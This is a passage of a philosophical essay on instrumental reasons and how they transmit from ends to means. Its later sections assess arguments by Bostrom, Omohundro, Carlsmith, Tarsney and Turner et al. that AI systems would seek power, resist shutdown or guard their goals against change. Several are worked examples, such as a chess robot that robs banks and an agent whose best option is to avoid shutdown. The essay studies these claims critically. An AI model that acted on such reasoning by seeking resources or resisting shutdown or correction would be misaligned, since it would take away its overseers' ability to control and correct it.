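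Stegenga nevertheless reports that they disagree about the lottery. He supposes that 0.1 per cent of rich people got their money by winning a lottery and that 30 per cent of people who aren't rich have bought tickets. He gets a ratio of 0.001 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.0033, and concludes that a reason to get rich gives no reason to buy a ticket. But his 0.1 per cent is the proportion of rich people who won, and the formula uses the proportion who bought tickets. If rich people who got their money in other ways buy tickets as often as people who aren't rich, that proportion is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3, or about 30.07 per cent, and the ratio is about 1.002. So a reason to get rich does give a tiny reason to buy a ticket, as positive relevance also implies.

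Rich people might buy fewer tickets than others, which would push the ratio below 1, but it would also push p(E|M) below p(E). Both changes would reflect the habits of rich people, not the effects of tickets. Stegenga wants to rule out such differences by comparing people who are alike in all other respects relevant to the end.

The same derivation undermines his treatment of Broome's case. He accepts that killing yourself makes it more likely that you won't feel hungry this afternoon, which is inconsistent with his claim that the likelihood ratio is far below 1. He gets the low ratio by counting people who kill themselves for other purposes, such as political protest, as not achieving the end. But they don't feel hungry this afternoon either, so they do achieve it. Nobody who feels hungry this afternoon has already killed himself, so p(M|not-E) is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

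Comparing people who pursue the end with people who pursue other ends could preserve his verdict, but the ratio would then measure how popular a means is among people who pursue that end. On that measure, a patient would have no reason to try an excellent new treatment that nobody had used yet.

The last check concerns Kolodny's objection. Stegenga says that the likelihood ratio is not sensitive to p(M), the probability that the person will take the means, because p(M) cancels out when we apply Bayes' theorem. It does cancel, but p(E) remains, and p(E) depends on p(M). Suppose the end has a probability of 0.9 if you take the means and 0.5 if you don't:

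| p(M) | p(E) | Gain in probability over the prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

The ratio, like the gain over the prior, falls as you become more likely to act. In one of Stegenga's examples, Deb studies every night, Sara watches television every night, and both have reasons to do well in a logic exam. He finds a ratio barely above 1 for Deb and a much higher one for Sara. He thinks this is right, because it would be pointless to advise Deb to study, and he adds that she must have plenty of other reasons to study. But advice can be pointless because someone is already following it. Elson's objection to the prior as a baseline also applies here. If the exam were Deb's only reason to study, the ratio would imply that she had hardly any reason to do it, because she was almost certain to study anyway.

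### Strong evidence and good prospects

A high ratio also doesn't mean that a means is likely to work. Stegenga supposes that 98 per cent of permanent-track jobs in philosophy go to people with doctorates from top-ranked universities, and that such people hold 0.1 per cent of other jobs. The ratio is 980, which he takes to show that the doctorate is practically necessary. But if one job in 100,000 is a permanent-track job in philosophy, someone with such a doctorate has only about a 1 per cent chance of having one (odds of about 980 to 100,000). Nora's solicitor has an 80 per cent chance of success, but a ratio of only 6.8. So the ratio may correctly rank several means to one end, but we can't use it to compare means to different ends.

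The ratio has the opposite problem with means that are nearly certain to work. If flipping a switch always lights the room, nobody who flips it ends up in the dark, so p(M|not-E) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Stegenga's preferred answer is that nothing is completely certain. But then a switch that works 99.99 per cent of the time would have a ratio ten times as high as one that works 99.9 per cent of the time, and the reasons to flip them are surely almost equal.

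He also suggests subtracting p(M|not-E) from p(M|E) instead of dividing. The difference is always defined, but it can rank the options wrongly. With Nora's original probabilities, the difference is about 0.18 for the solicitor and 0.28 for the letter. The letter scores higher because she is much more likely to write one, although the solicitor is more likely to get the boiler repaired.

These results make sense if the ratio measures evidence. Learning that someone has a doctorate from a top university is excellent evidence that she teaches philosophy, compared with learning nothing about her. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* discusses a related difference between evidence and reasons for action. If one thing is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. But a promise to help is a reason to help, while helping is not a reason to have promised.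 Any rule that relies only on raising probabilities fails to capture this asymmetry, since doing well in the exam also makes it more likely that Deb studied. Bedke avoids the problem by requiring that the end be more likely in virtue of the action.

Stegenga adds the requirement that a means must make the end more likely in every background context, or at least more likely in one and less likely in none. The motivating example is birth-control pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. The pills might therefore reduce thrombosis among women in general, but they would only increase the risk for Anne, a nun who won't get pregnant. The requirement correctly implies that the pills are not a means for Anne to avoid thrombosis, but it seems too strict for someone who doesn't know which context she is in. A vaccine that protects almost everyone but harms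 a few people with an undetected allergy would not count as a means to staying healthy, even for a person who had excellent reason to take it.

### Breathing as a means to marriage

Stegenga asks whether Centralia, who has reasons to get married, thereby has a reason to breathe. Everyone who gets married breathes, so p(M|E) is 1. But people need to breathe for nearly everything else too, so p(M|not-E) is only just below 1, and the ratio of the two is barely above 1. He concludes that breathing is a means to getting married, but a very weak one. Finding a suitable spouse is a much better strategy. This fits the way people talk, since nobody would recommend breathing as a way to get married.

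Multiplying weight by probability gives a different answer. Suppose Centralia's reason to marry has strength 10 and she has a 0.6 chance of marrying if she goes on breathing. She then has a reason of strength 6 to breathe. Bedke's measure gives the same figure if one of her options is to stop breathing, because she would have no chance of marrying if she stopped.

Stegenga could say, as he does about positive relevance, that Centralia has plenty of reason to breathe but that very little of it comes from marriage. But every other end that requires breathing passes on just as little. When a means is necessary, p(E) equals p(E|M) × p(M), so the gain in probability over the prior is p(E|M) × (1 − p(M)). If the chance that Centralia will go on breathing is 0.9999, each end that requires breathing gives her one ten-thousandth of the reason that it would give on the first measure. The total across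 all her ends shrinks by the same factor. She would have almost no instrumental reason to breathe, although nearly everything she has reason to do depends on it.

Breathing's low score also depends less on how widely useful it is than on how many people do it. A large fortune is useful for many ends too, but few people have one, so it would not get a low ratio for this reason.

### Adding up over several ends

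Nora also has a reason of strength 6 to visit her sister in the spring. She has a 0.9 chance of affording the trip if she doesn't hire the solicitor, but his fee would reduce that to 0.3. On the first measure, her reasons add up to 9.8 (8 + 1.8) for hiring him, 10.4 (5 + 5.4) for writing the letter, and 6.4 (1 + 5.4) for waiting, so she has most reason to write the letter.

The totals are 7, 7.6 and 3.6 if we use the gain over the worst option, and 1.06, 1.66 and −2.34 if we use the gain over the prior. The gaps between the options are the same each time, because these measures subtract a fixed amount for each end, whatever the option. So the choice among the first three measures affects whether Nora has a reason to wait and how strong it is, but not what she has most reason to do. But if we multiply the likelihood ratio by the strength of each reason and add the results, the solicitor wins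 by 68.6 to 27.3.

Evers (2011), in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, connects the first measure with expected utility. In Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, an action's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the action. If we treat each end as an outcome, an action's total is its expected utility, and the action with the highest total maximises expected utility.

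The match is exact only if getting two ends together is worth the sum of what they are worth separately, which is not true of a left shoe and a right shoe. Bedke warns against simply adding up reasons when ends are not independent. For example, you may be able to have dinner and listen to music on the same evening, but not to finish a paper and mark your students' essays. If the values do add up, though, dependence doesn't make the total wrong. Suppose two ends are each worth 10 and staying at home gives each a 0.5 chance. If they always come together, you have a 0.5 chance of 20. If they exclude each other, you are certain to get one of them, worth 10. The expected total is 10 either way.

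This helps with an example from Nair's *"Adding Up" Reasons* (2021). A film and a restaurant are on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither is worth the toll by itself, but together they are. If they are at the same time, so you can't go to both, the two reasons to cross are no stronger together than either would be alone. Suppose each is worth $15 to you. If you can go to both, the total is $30, more than the toll. If you can go to only one and are equally likely to choose either, each contributes $7.50 and the total is $15.

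We also have to avoid counting the same end twice. In an example from Itai Sher that Nair quotes, one reason for a medical treatment is that it would prolong your life by at least a year, and another is that it would prolong it by at least two. Adding them would count the first year twice. Facts that bear on a single end don't simply add up either. Evers (2010) observes in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons* that there may be a thousand reasons for doing something, but they can't raise a probability above 1.

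Expected utility, like a ranking without a baseline, also doesn't tell us whether there is any reason for an option taken by itself, which a theory of reasons might be expected to explain. In Schwarz's example, the expected value of getting a coffee is higher if you assume you have won the lottery, but winning is not a reason to get one. Sher therefore measures how strongly a fact supports one action over another by how much it increases the expected difference in value between them. Winning the lottery makes things better whether or not you get a coffee, so it supports neither option over the other. This measure needs no baseline, but the reasons it measures are contrastive.

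Bedke thinks there is also a real difference between a reason for one option and a reason against another. He compares a man who must either kill one person or let someone else kill twenty with a person who may choose who gets a genie's wish or let the genie choose. The first has only reasons against his options, and the second has only reasons for them. Comparing expected utilities would show only which option was better. Bedke also leaves room for reasons that work as constraints, which might rule out some options before any adding. If a constraint ruled out stealing the money for a solicitor, a higher chance of getting the boiler repaired would not change that.

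### Weight and "ought"

If someone ought to do something, it seems to follow that the balance of her reasons favours it. Evers argues that this is hard to explain on Stephen Finlay's theory of "ought". According to Finlay, claims about what someone ought to do are relative to an end, which often goes unstated. Roughly, Nora ought to hire the solicitor, in order to get her boiler repaired, because this makes the repair more likely than anything else she can do.

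Strictly, Finlay's definition starts from the probability of the means given the end, as Stegenga's ratio does. On Finlay's account, she ought to hire the solicitor if that is the option she is most likely to have taken, given that she gets the repair. Her habits don't affect the answer, because Finlay assumes that all the options are equally likely to be chosen.

With a single end, we could measure the strength of reasons by probability alone, and Nora would have most reason to take the option she ought to take. With several ends, probability isn't enough, because some ends matter more than others. We may have less reason to do something that is very likely to achieve a trivial end than something that has a modest chance of achieving an important one. Finlay could say that a further end settles the matter, but Evers doubts that there always is one. When prudence and morality conflict, for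 example, it is not clear what further end could determine which to follow.

Evers therefore considers Finlay's own suggestion that the strength of a reason depends on the end's importance as well as its probability. But this breaks the link between reasons and "ought". It is true both that Nora ought to hire the solicitor in order to get the boiler repaired and that, once her trip counts too, the balance of her reasons favours writing a letter, but neither claim follows from the other.

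We could restore the link by saying that "ought" is always relative to the end of maximising expected utility. Evers thinks Finlay can't accept this, because there would be no difference between "ought" and "must" when only one action maximises expected utility. It would also make moral claims partly about the speaker's own preferences, which Finlay wants to avoid.

Evers is willing to give up the strict entailment, because people normally say that someone ought to do something only if they prefer it to the alternatives. If so, we can usually infer what a speaker thinks the balance of reasons favours, even though the words don't entail it. The inference is less safe when the speaker names an end. "To win the election, you ought to lie" may be true even if the speaker thinks you have far more reason to tell the truth and lose.

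Evers also doubts that Finlay needs all of expected utility theory, because people's preferences are often indefinite and sometimes violate the theory's axioms. On a simpler view, the balance of reasons depends on how much the speaker cares that each action promotes its ends to the extent that it does. This view still accounts for importance and probability but doesn't assign a number to either. On a value-based theory of reasons, the value of the end would replace how much the speaker cares.

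## Power as a general-purpose means

Nora could spend the same money on a solicitor or on a visit to her sister. Money, time, information and influence over other people are general-purpose means, meaning they are useful for many different ends. Power, in the sense that matters for instrumental convergence, is control over resources and options that serve many ends. A person can gain some of it without gaining authority over anyone, for instance by learning to drive or saving a year's wages.

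Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes power as the ability to bring about whatever you happen to want from power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether you want them or not. A hermit who only wants to sit undisturbed in an empty valley has plenty of power in the first sense and very little in the second. We should use the second sense when asking whether power helps with nearly any end, because only that sense lets us say how powerful someone is without knowing what she wants.

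One person can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza. But if the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't block it.

### Goods with a use in almost any life

Rawls (1999) gives the best-known philosophical account of general-purpose means in *A Theory of Justice*. He calls them primary goods, "things that every rational man is presumed to want" because they are normally useful whatever a person plans to do with his life. The main ones that a society distributes are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Health and intelligence are also primary goods, but society has less direct control over them.

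Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their own aims. To explain how they could choose to their own advantage without knowing what they want, he has them assume that they want more primary goods rather than fewer. He admits that some of them may later discover that, for religious or other reasons, they don't. It is still rational to ask for a larger share, since nobody is "compelled to accept more if they do not wish to".

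This is close to an argument for power, but it is easier to make in Rawls's setting. His choosers pick the rules by which a society shares out goods, so they don't have to take goods from anyone or run risks to get them. He also assumes that they aren't envious and don't try to gain relative to one another, which leaves out a common motive for wanting power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the "powers" on his list of primary goods are legal and institutional abilities that come with an office, such as a judge's ability to pass sentence, and not simply abilities to affect outcomes or influence people.

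Rawls doesn't assume that having more general-purpose means is always much better. He defends his principles partly on the grounds that they would guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum, and that the people choosing the principles may have little reason to gamble that minimum for greater gains. His defence of general-purpose means, which is the best known, therefore mainly supports having enough of them.

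Other philosophers have looked for reasons that people have whatever their goals. Sharadin finds the idea in a common interpretation of Kant's argument for a duty to help others. Human beings are limited and will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, so each has a reason to want to live among people disposed to give it. Christine Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have a reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this. Mark Schroeder's desire-based theory of reasons seems to leave no room for moral reasons that everyone shares. He replies that some actions might promote people's goals whatever those goals are.

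These arguments need different transmission principles. If people sometimes can't achieve their goals without help, help is sometimes a necessary means, so even Necessary Means Transmission covers those cases. The capacity to have goals is arguably necessary for pursuing any goal. Schroeder needs only the weaker claim that an action promotes every goal. Wealth and power are harder cases because people can often achieve their goals without them.

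### The argument from added options

There is a simple argument that power is useful whatever a person's end is. Suppose that some power adds to her options, removes none of them and requires no sacrifice. Whatever her end is, the option that was best for achieving it is still available, so her best chance of achieving it is at least as high as before.

In symbols, let A be the set of options she has without the power and A⁺ the larger set she has with it. Then, for any end E,

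max p(E|a) over a in A⁺ ≥ max p(E|a) over a in A.

If she has several ends, we can replace the probability with expected utility and the argument still works.

The conclusion is only that her best chance can't fall, so it may stay the same. In Sharadin's example, someone buying a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. For the argument to show that power helps, at least one of the new options has to be better for the end than every old one. J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, also objects that if "power" just means a cost-free ability to pursue your ends effectively, then power is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful is uninteresting. The interesting question is how often real forms of power meet the argument's conditions.

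Gaining most forms of power closes off some options. A judge can't campaign for a political party, and a film star can't shop unnoticed. Tarsney mentions that pursuing power may rule out a quiet private life. The point that nobody has to accept more power than she wants helps here only if she can refuse the power or give it back. Even giving it back may not undo all its effects. For example, a lottery winner can give away her winnings, but her relatives will still have asked her for loans.

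An old option can also remain available but become less effective. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to get through the year without being attacked, and her safe has a time lock that she can't override. Robbers know this, so they have no reason to threaten her. If the manufacturer gives her an override code, she can still do everything she did before, but she is now worth threatening. The argument assumes that each old option is as likely to achieve the end as before, which can be false when other people respond to what someone is able to do.

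Gaining power usually has drawbacks too. Tarsney describes a choice between accepting a weaker position and taking a gamble that leads either to a stronger position or to a bad outcome. Suppose an end has a 0.5 chance of being achieved from the weaker position, a 0.8 chance from the stronger one and no chance if the gamble fails. If the probability of failure is q, the gamble gives the end a chance of 0.8 × (1 − q), which is better than 0.5 only if q is below 0.375. For an end that the stronger position would raise only from 0.5 to 0.51, q would have to be below about 0.02. For the stick of gum, no risk would be worth taking.

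The last condition is easy to miss because it concerns the person rather than the power. The argument is about the best she could do with her options, and she may not do it. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their goals won't change and certain they will keep choosing whatever serves those goals best. People often can't be certain of either. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to misuse his freedom when he heard the Sirens.

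Suppose a student has a 0.7 chance of finishing his medical degree on his present income. If he inherited a fortune and spent it on tutors and childcare, his chance would be 0.9. In fact he would spend it in casinos, and his chance would fall to 0.3. Whether his degree gives him a reason to want the fortune depends on whether we compare 0.7 with 0.9 or with 0.3, and actualists and possibilists disagree about this as they did about the patient's day off. The same problem arises if power changes what people care about. If a campaigner expects to lose interest in her cause after a few years in office, the cause gives her less reason to seek office.

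### Can we rank positions by power?

Tarsney turns this argument into a formal theory. He represents a situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in a finite number of possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice. Each strategy yields a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

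He then asks whether an agent whose goals we know nothing about is likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. He supposes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we draw its utilities at random, subject to three conditions. The draw doesn't favour any outcome over any other, doesn't rule out any range of possible utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes. A kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to pick the more powerful position as the other one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick it, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1.

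The answer depends on what "a wider range" means, and Tarsney considers four possibilities:

| One position is more powerful than another if … | Convergence |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that the other offers, and more | strict |
| it offers every lottery that the other offers, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | absolute |
| it meets the first condition after we swap some of the outcomes | weak |
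| it meets the second condition after we swap some of the outcomes | strict |

The first row is the argument from added options. Extra options never leave an agent worse off, and they help agents with some goals, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose them. In the second row, the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains something.

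Swapping outcomes lets us compare positions that offer different things. A voucher for a holiday in either Norway or Peru gives more power, in this sense, than a ticket to Spain, although it won't take anyone to Spain. If we know nothing about someone's tastes, there is a two in three chance that she prefers the voucher. But someone who prefers Spain should take the ticket. So on this fairly natural way of thinking about power, a position's greater power may not help at all with a particular end.

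Tarsney thinks these results lend some support to more specific claims about survival, information and resources. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened if it had been destroyed, so survival adds options. (There are exceptions, such as a man who wants his children to collect on his life insurance.) An agent that gets free information can always ignore it, so the information doesn't remove any options. The case for resources is weaker, because only an idealised resource would help with every possible end.

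He also accepts that real choices rarely if ever satisfy the conditions in the first two rows, because most actions close off something that another action would leave open. Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank any two positions and predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose, unless we assume more about those goals.

His proof uses two positions that different agents would rank differently. In the case with four outcomes, a firm has four applicants for a job and would otherwise choose among them by lot. A manager can have one of two powers. A veto lets her strike out one applicant, after which each of the other three has a 1/3 chance. A recommendation raises one applicant's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

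If the manager would be happy with anyone except Smith, the veto guarantees her a satisfactory colleague, while the recommendation leaves a 1/6 chance of Smith. If she would be happy only with Jones, the recommendation gives her a 1/2 chance of getting him, and the veto gives her a 1/3 chance. Neither position is more powerful in a way that would let us predict her choice. To do that, we have to know whether she is easy or hard to please, which is a fact about her goals.

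The one important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, which is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI agents with a good chance of getting such power than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky. Even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good or who would have to give up a great deal to get it.

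### Holding power and seeking it

The argument from added options is about having power, but a means is something a person does, such as accepting power, seeking it, keeping it or giving it up. An end can support some of these actions but not others.

Suppose a woman wants her town to have a hospital. The chance of getting one is 0.7 if she is mayor and 0.4 if she organises a petition instead of standing for election. If she stands and loses, it is 0.3, because the winner will resent her. If her chance of winning is s, standing gives the hospital a chance of

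0.7s + 0.3(1 − s),

which is better than the petition only if s is above 0.25. An outsider with a 10 per cent chance of winning would do better to organise the petition, although she would be well placed to get the hospital if somebody made her mayor. A mayor already in office has a strong reason to stay there, since resigning to organise the petition would cut the chance from 0.7 to 0.4. So the reason to keep power can be much stronger than the reason to seek it.

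Seeking power can be the wrong choice even when it is sure to succeed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates the claim that having something would make many goals more likely to be achieved from the claim that agents will pursue it.

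An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney thinks this possibility would prevent any kind of power from being absolutely convergent, since the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. He doubts that it would undermine the weaker kinds of convergence, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

### Four options and three goals

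We can now compare the principles by applying them all to one case. Imagine an agent, which could be a company or an AI system, that might have any of three goals. One is demanding, such as eradicating a disease. Another is easy, such as keeping a small museum open. The third is to stay moderately wealthy. The agent has four options, which give the goals these probabilities:

| Option | Demanding goal | Easy goal | Staying moderately wealthy |
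|---|---|---|---|
| Seek extreme resources | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Seek moderate resources | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Work with what it has | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seeking extreme resources is slightly worse for the easy goal than the two options below it, because it takes attention away from the museum. It is disastrous for the third goal, because it is likely to make the agent extremely wealthy. If a benefactor merely offered the agent extreme resources, and the agent could refuse them without any loss, the offer couldn't reduce its best chance of achieving any of the goals. The figures are low because the agent has to seek the resources and live with the result.

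Extreme resources aren't necessary for any of these goals, because the agent has some chance of achieving each one without them. Necessary Means Transmission therefore gives the agent no reason to seek extreme resources. This would change for the demanding goal if the chances in the middle two rows were zero. The principle does give the agent a reason not to shut down, whichever goal it has.

None of the options is strictly sufficient for any of the goals. But if a 0.98 chance is near enough, then on Way's earlier principle the agent has a reason to seek extreme resources to keep the museum open. It probably has one on Raz's principle too, because this plan has a reasonable chance of working. A 0.05 chance is presumably too low, so on Raz's principle the goal of staying moderately wealthy gives the agent no such reason. On Liberal Transmission, the agent has a reason to seek extreme resources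 whenever doing so helps, so the implications for the second and third goals depend on what "helps" means. Whichever goal it has, the agent can comply with Generic Instrumental Reason without seeking extreme resources.

The following table shows, for several other views, whether each goal supports seeking extreme resources. For Best and Optimal Means Transmission, it treats each option as a complete plan and ranks plans by probability alone.

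| View | Demanding goal | Easy goal | Staying moderately wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or Optimal Means Transmission | yes | no | no |
| Baseline of zero | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline of the worst option | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline of the prior, if all four options are equally likely | yes | yes | no |
| Baseline of doing nothing, if that means working with what it has | yes | no | no |
| Rather than seeking moderate resources | yes | no | no |
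| Rather than shutting down | yes | yes | yes |

Only the demanding goal supports seeking extreme resources on every view in the table. The worst option gives every goal a zero chance of success, so using it as the baseline is the same as using zero. On either baseline, seeking extreme resources counts as a means to staying moderately wealthy, even though it would defeat that goal 19 times out of 20.

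Small changes in the description alter some of the other verdicts. If "doing nothing" means shutting down, all three goals support seeking extreme resources over doing nothing. If all four options are equally likely, the prior probability of the easy goal is 0.74, and seeking extreme resources raises that probability. If the agent has only a 0.001 chance of shutting down and is equally likely to take each of the other options, the prior is about 0.986, and seeking extreme resources lowers it. Finlay's comparison with not doing the action depends on what the agent would do instead. If an outcome can fit each goal only perfectly or not at all, expected fit is the same as probability and gives the same results as the contrastive rows.

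The strengths of the reasons are odder still, because the strongest reason to seek extreme resources comes from a goal that doesn't need them. Suppose that the reason for each goal has strength 10. If we multiply this by the probability of success, the demanding goal gives a reason of strength 6 to seek extreme resources, the easy goal gives one of 9.8, and the goal of staying moderately wealthy gives one of 0.5. (Bedke's measure gives the same figures, because the worst option has no chance of success.) The easy goal gives a strong reason because extreme resources would probably keep the museum open, but it gives slightly stronger reasons, of 9.9 each, to seek moderate resources and to work with what the agent has.

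If an agent has all three goals at once, the strengths add up to 16.3 for seeking extreme resources, 20.9 for seeking moderate resources and 19.9 for working with what it has. The agent then has most reason to seek moderate resources, even though that isn't the best option for the demanding goal or for staying moderately wealthy.

People who say that every agent needs resources may have in mind the difference between the bottom two rows of the first table. If the agent works with what it has instead of shutting down, its chances rise by 0.05 for the demanding goal, 0.99 for the easy one and 0.95 for the third. Seeking moderate resources adds another 0.15 for the demanding goal, changes nothing for the easy one and subtracts 0.05 for the third. Seeking extreme resources instead of moderate ones adds a further 0.40 for the demanding goal but subtracts 0.01 for the easy one and 0.85 for the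 third. All three goals require some resources, but only the demanding one is better served by seeking extreme ones.

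## Which principle the arguments about AI and power use

On some principles but not others, the goal of keeping a small museum open gave the agent with four options a reason to seek extreme resources. Arguments that advanced AI systems would seek power regardless of their goals also depend on which principle we accept. The principle is rarely stated, so we have to infer it from the wording.

### Bostrom: making the goal more likely

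In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A brilliant AI system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. We therefore can't infer a system's goal from its intelligence, but Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of what it will do. Survival and resources, for example, would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations, so he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

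This is a probability-raising claim with no stated baseline. Bostrom's argument about survival has the same form. An agent with a goal for the future can often make the goal more likely by still being around to work on it, which Bostrom says "creates an instrumental reason" to try to be around. The argument is strong when we compare surviving with not surviving, which is the natural comparison here. But extreme resources may be no better for a goal than moderate ones, as in the museum example, and we can't tell from a probability-raising claim alone which comparison to make.

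He argues similarly that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to act on its present goals later if it still has them. He then lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its agreements so that others will trust it, or drop a rarely used part of its goals because storing that part takes too many resources. In such cases, the agent may still have a reason to keep its goals as they are, but other reasons outweigh it.

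Just before he states the thesis, Bostrom also says that some objectives are "useful intermediaries" to almost any final goal, which sounds more like Liberal Transmission. Later writers often prefer this wording. Thorstad quotes several, including Adam Bales and Leonard Dung, who describe the convergent goals simply as useful for a wide range of final goals. The two readings rarely differ about power, because power that helps achieve a goal usually also makes achieving it more likely than having no power would.

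The larger difference is that Bostrom starts from goals, while Kiesewetter and Gertken's principles start from final reasons. On a value-based theory, there is presumably no reason to count sand, so no reason passes to the means of counting it. Bostrom's instrumental reasons must therefore be relative to whatever the agent wants, as on a desire-based theory. This fits his argument, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and he allows that a very intelligent agent might not respond to objective reasons.

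### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who wrote about "basic AI drives". Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI system will have unless something counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

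Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot needs computational resources to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it will develop subgoals of acquiring more computational power and money, and that its harmless goal therefore motivates harmful activities such as robbing banks.

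Each step of this argument needs a different principle. The robot can't play without some computing power, so Necessary Means Transmission gives it a reason to have some, but not to have more than it needs. Books and tutors would help but aren't necessary, so the reason to get money for them depends on a principle that also covers merely helpful means. Robbing a bank is one way of getting the money. Under Generic Instrumental Reason, the robot could satisfy its reason to get money by entering tournaments with cash prizes instead. Only something like Liberal Transmission gives it a reason to rob the bank in particular, and even then only if the robbery would help its chess, which it wouldn't if the police switched the robot off.

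Omohundro may not be relying on a transmission principle. According to the summary in Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as economic utility functions and try to behave like rational economic agents. Such an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. His claim would then be that getting more resources is usually the best option, not just a helpful one.

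This reading fits Omohundro's predictions better. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same architecture, which seems hard to derive from the claim that resources would help. But the chess example doesn't show that robbing a bank is the best thing the robot could do, since it might do better to spend the time practising.

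### Carlsmith's six claims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI contains a longer argument. Thorstad presents it as six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
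4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, while Thorstad states them without conditions. According to Thorstad, instrumental convergence supports the third claim because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable, and the fourth because power is valuable to agents with many different goals.

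"Valuable" most naturally means helpful, but the two claims place different requirements on it. The fourth claim is only about some misaligned systems, so a few with demanding goals could make it true, provided that seeking power was their best option, even if most goals did not support seeking power.

The third claim is more general, and its support depends heavily on which amounts of power we compare. Almost any goal would be better served by some power than by none, but many goals, including keeping a museum open, would be served no better by great power than by modest resources. A designer who wants a system that won't seek great power only needs a goal like these. So the difficulty of finding a goal for which power has no value doesn't show that a safe goal is hard to find.

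### The theorems: what the best plan involves

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Unlike the arguments above, their results describe what an agent will do if it always takes the best option for its goal. This is a best-means standard, and it needs no transmission principle.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest models in 2015, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) restates it. An agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximise their total value over time. Suppose it is indifferent to what happens in one region. If it can take resources from there without using up more than it gains, and can use them to produce more value elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This also holds for a region the agent cares about,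 as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. For example, if ruining a meadow could lose at most 10 units of value and its resources would add 12 units elsewhere, the agent will take them.

We could restate this in terms of reasons, though the theorem doesn't need us to. If the agent has a final reason to maximise the total, Best Means Transmission gives it a reason to extract resources from the region, because every optimal strategy involves doing so. One of Thorstad's criticisms is that the conclusion depends on how much the agent cares about each region. If its designers made it care a lot about the region where humans live, it would bring resources in rather than take them out.

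Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions are best for most goals. They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The power of a state is roughly the reward an agent could get from then on by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power.

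Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so staying on is optimal in the other four.

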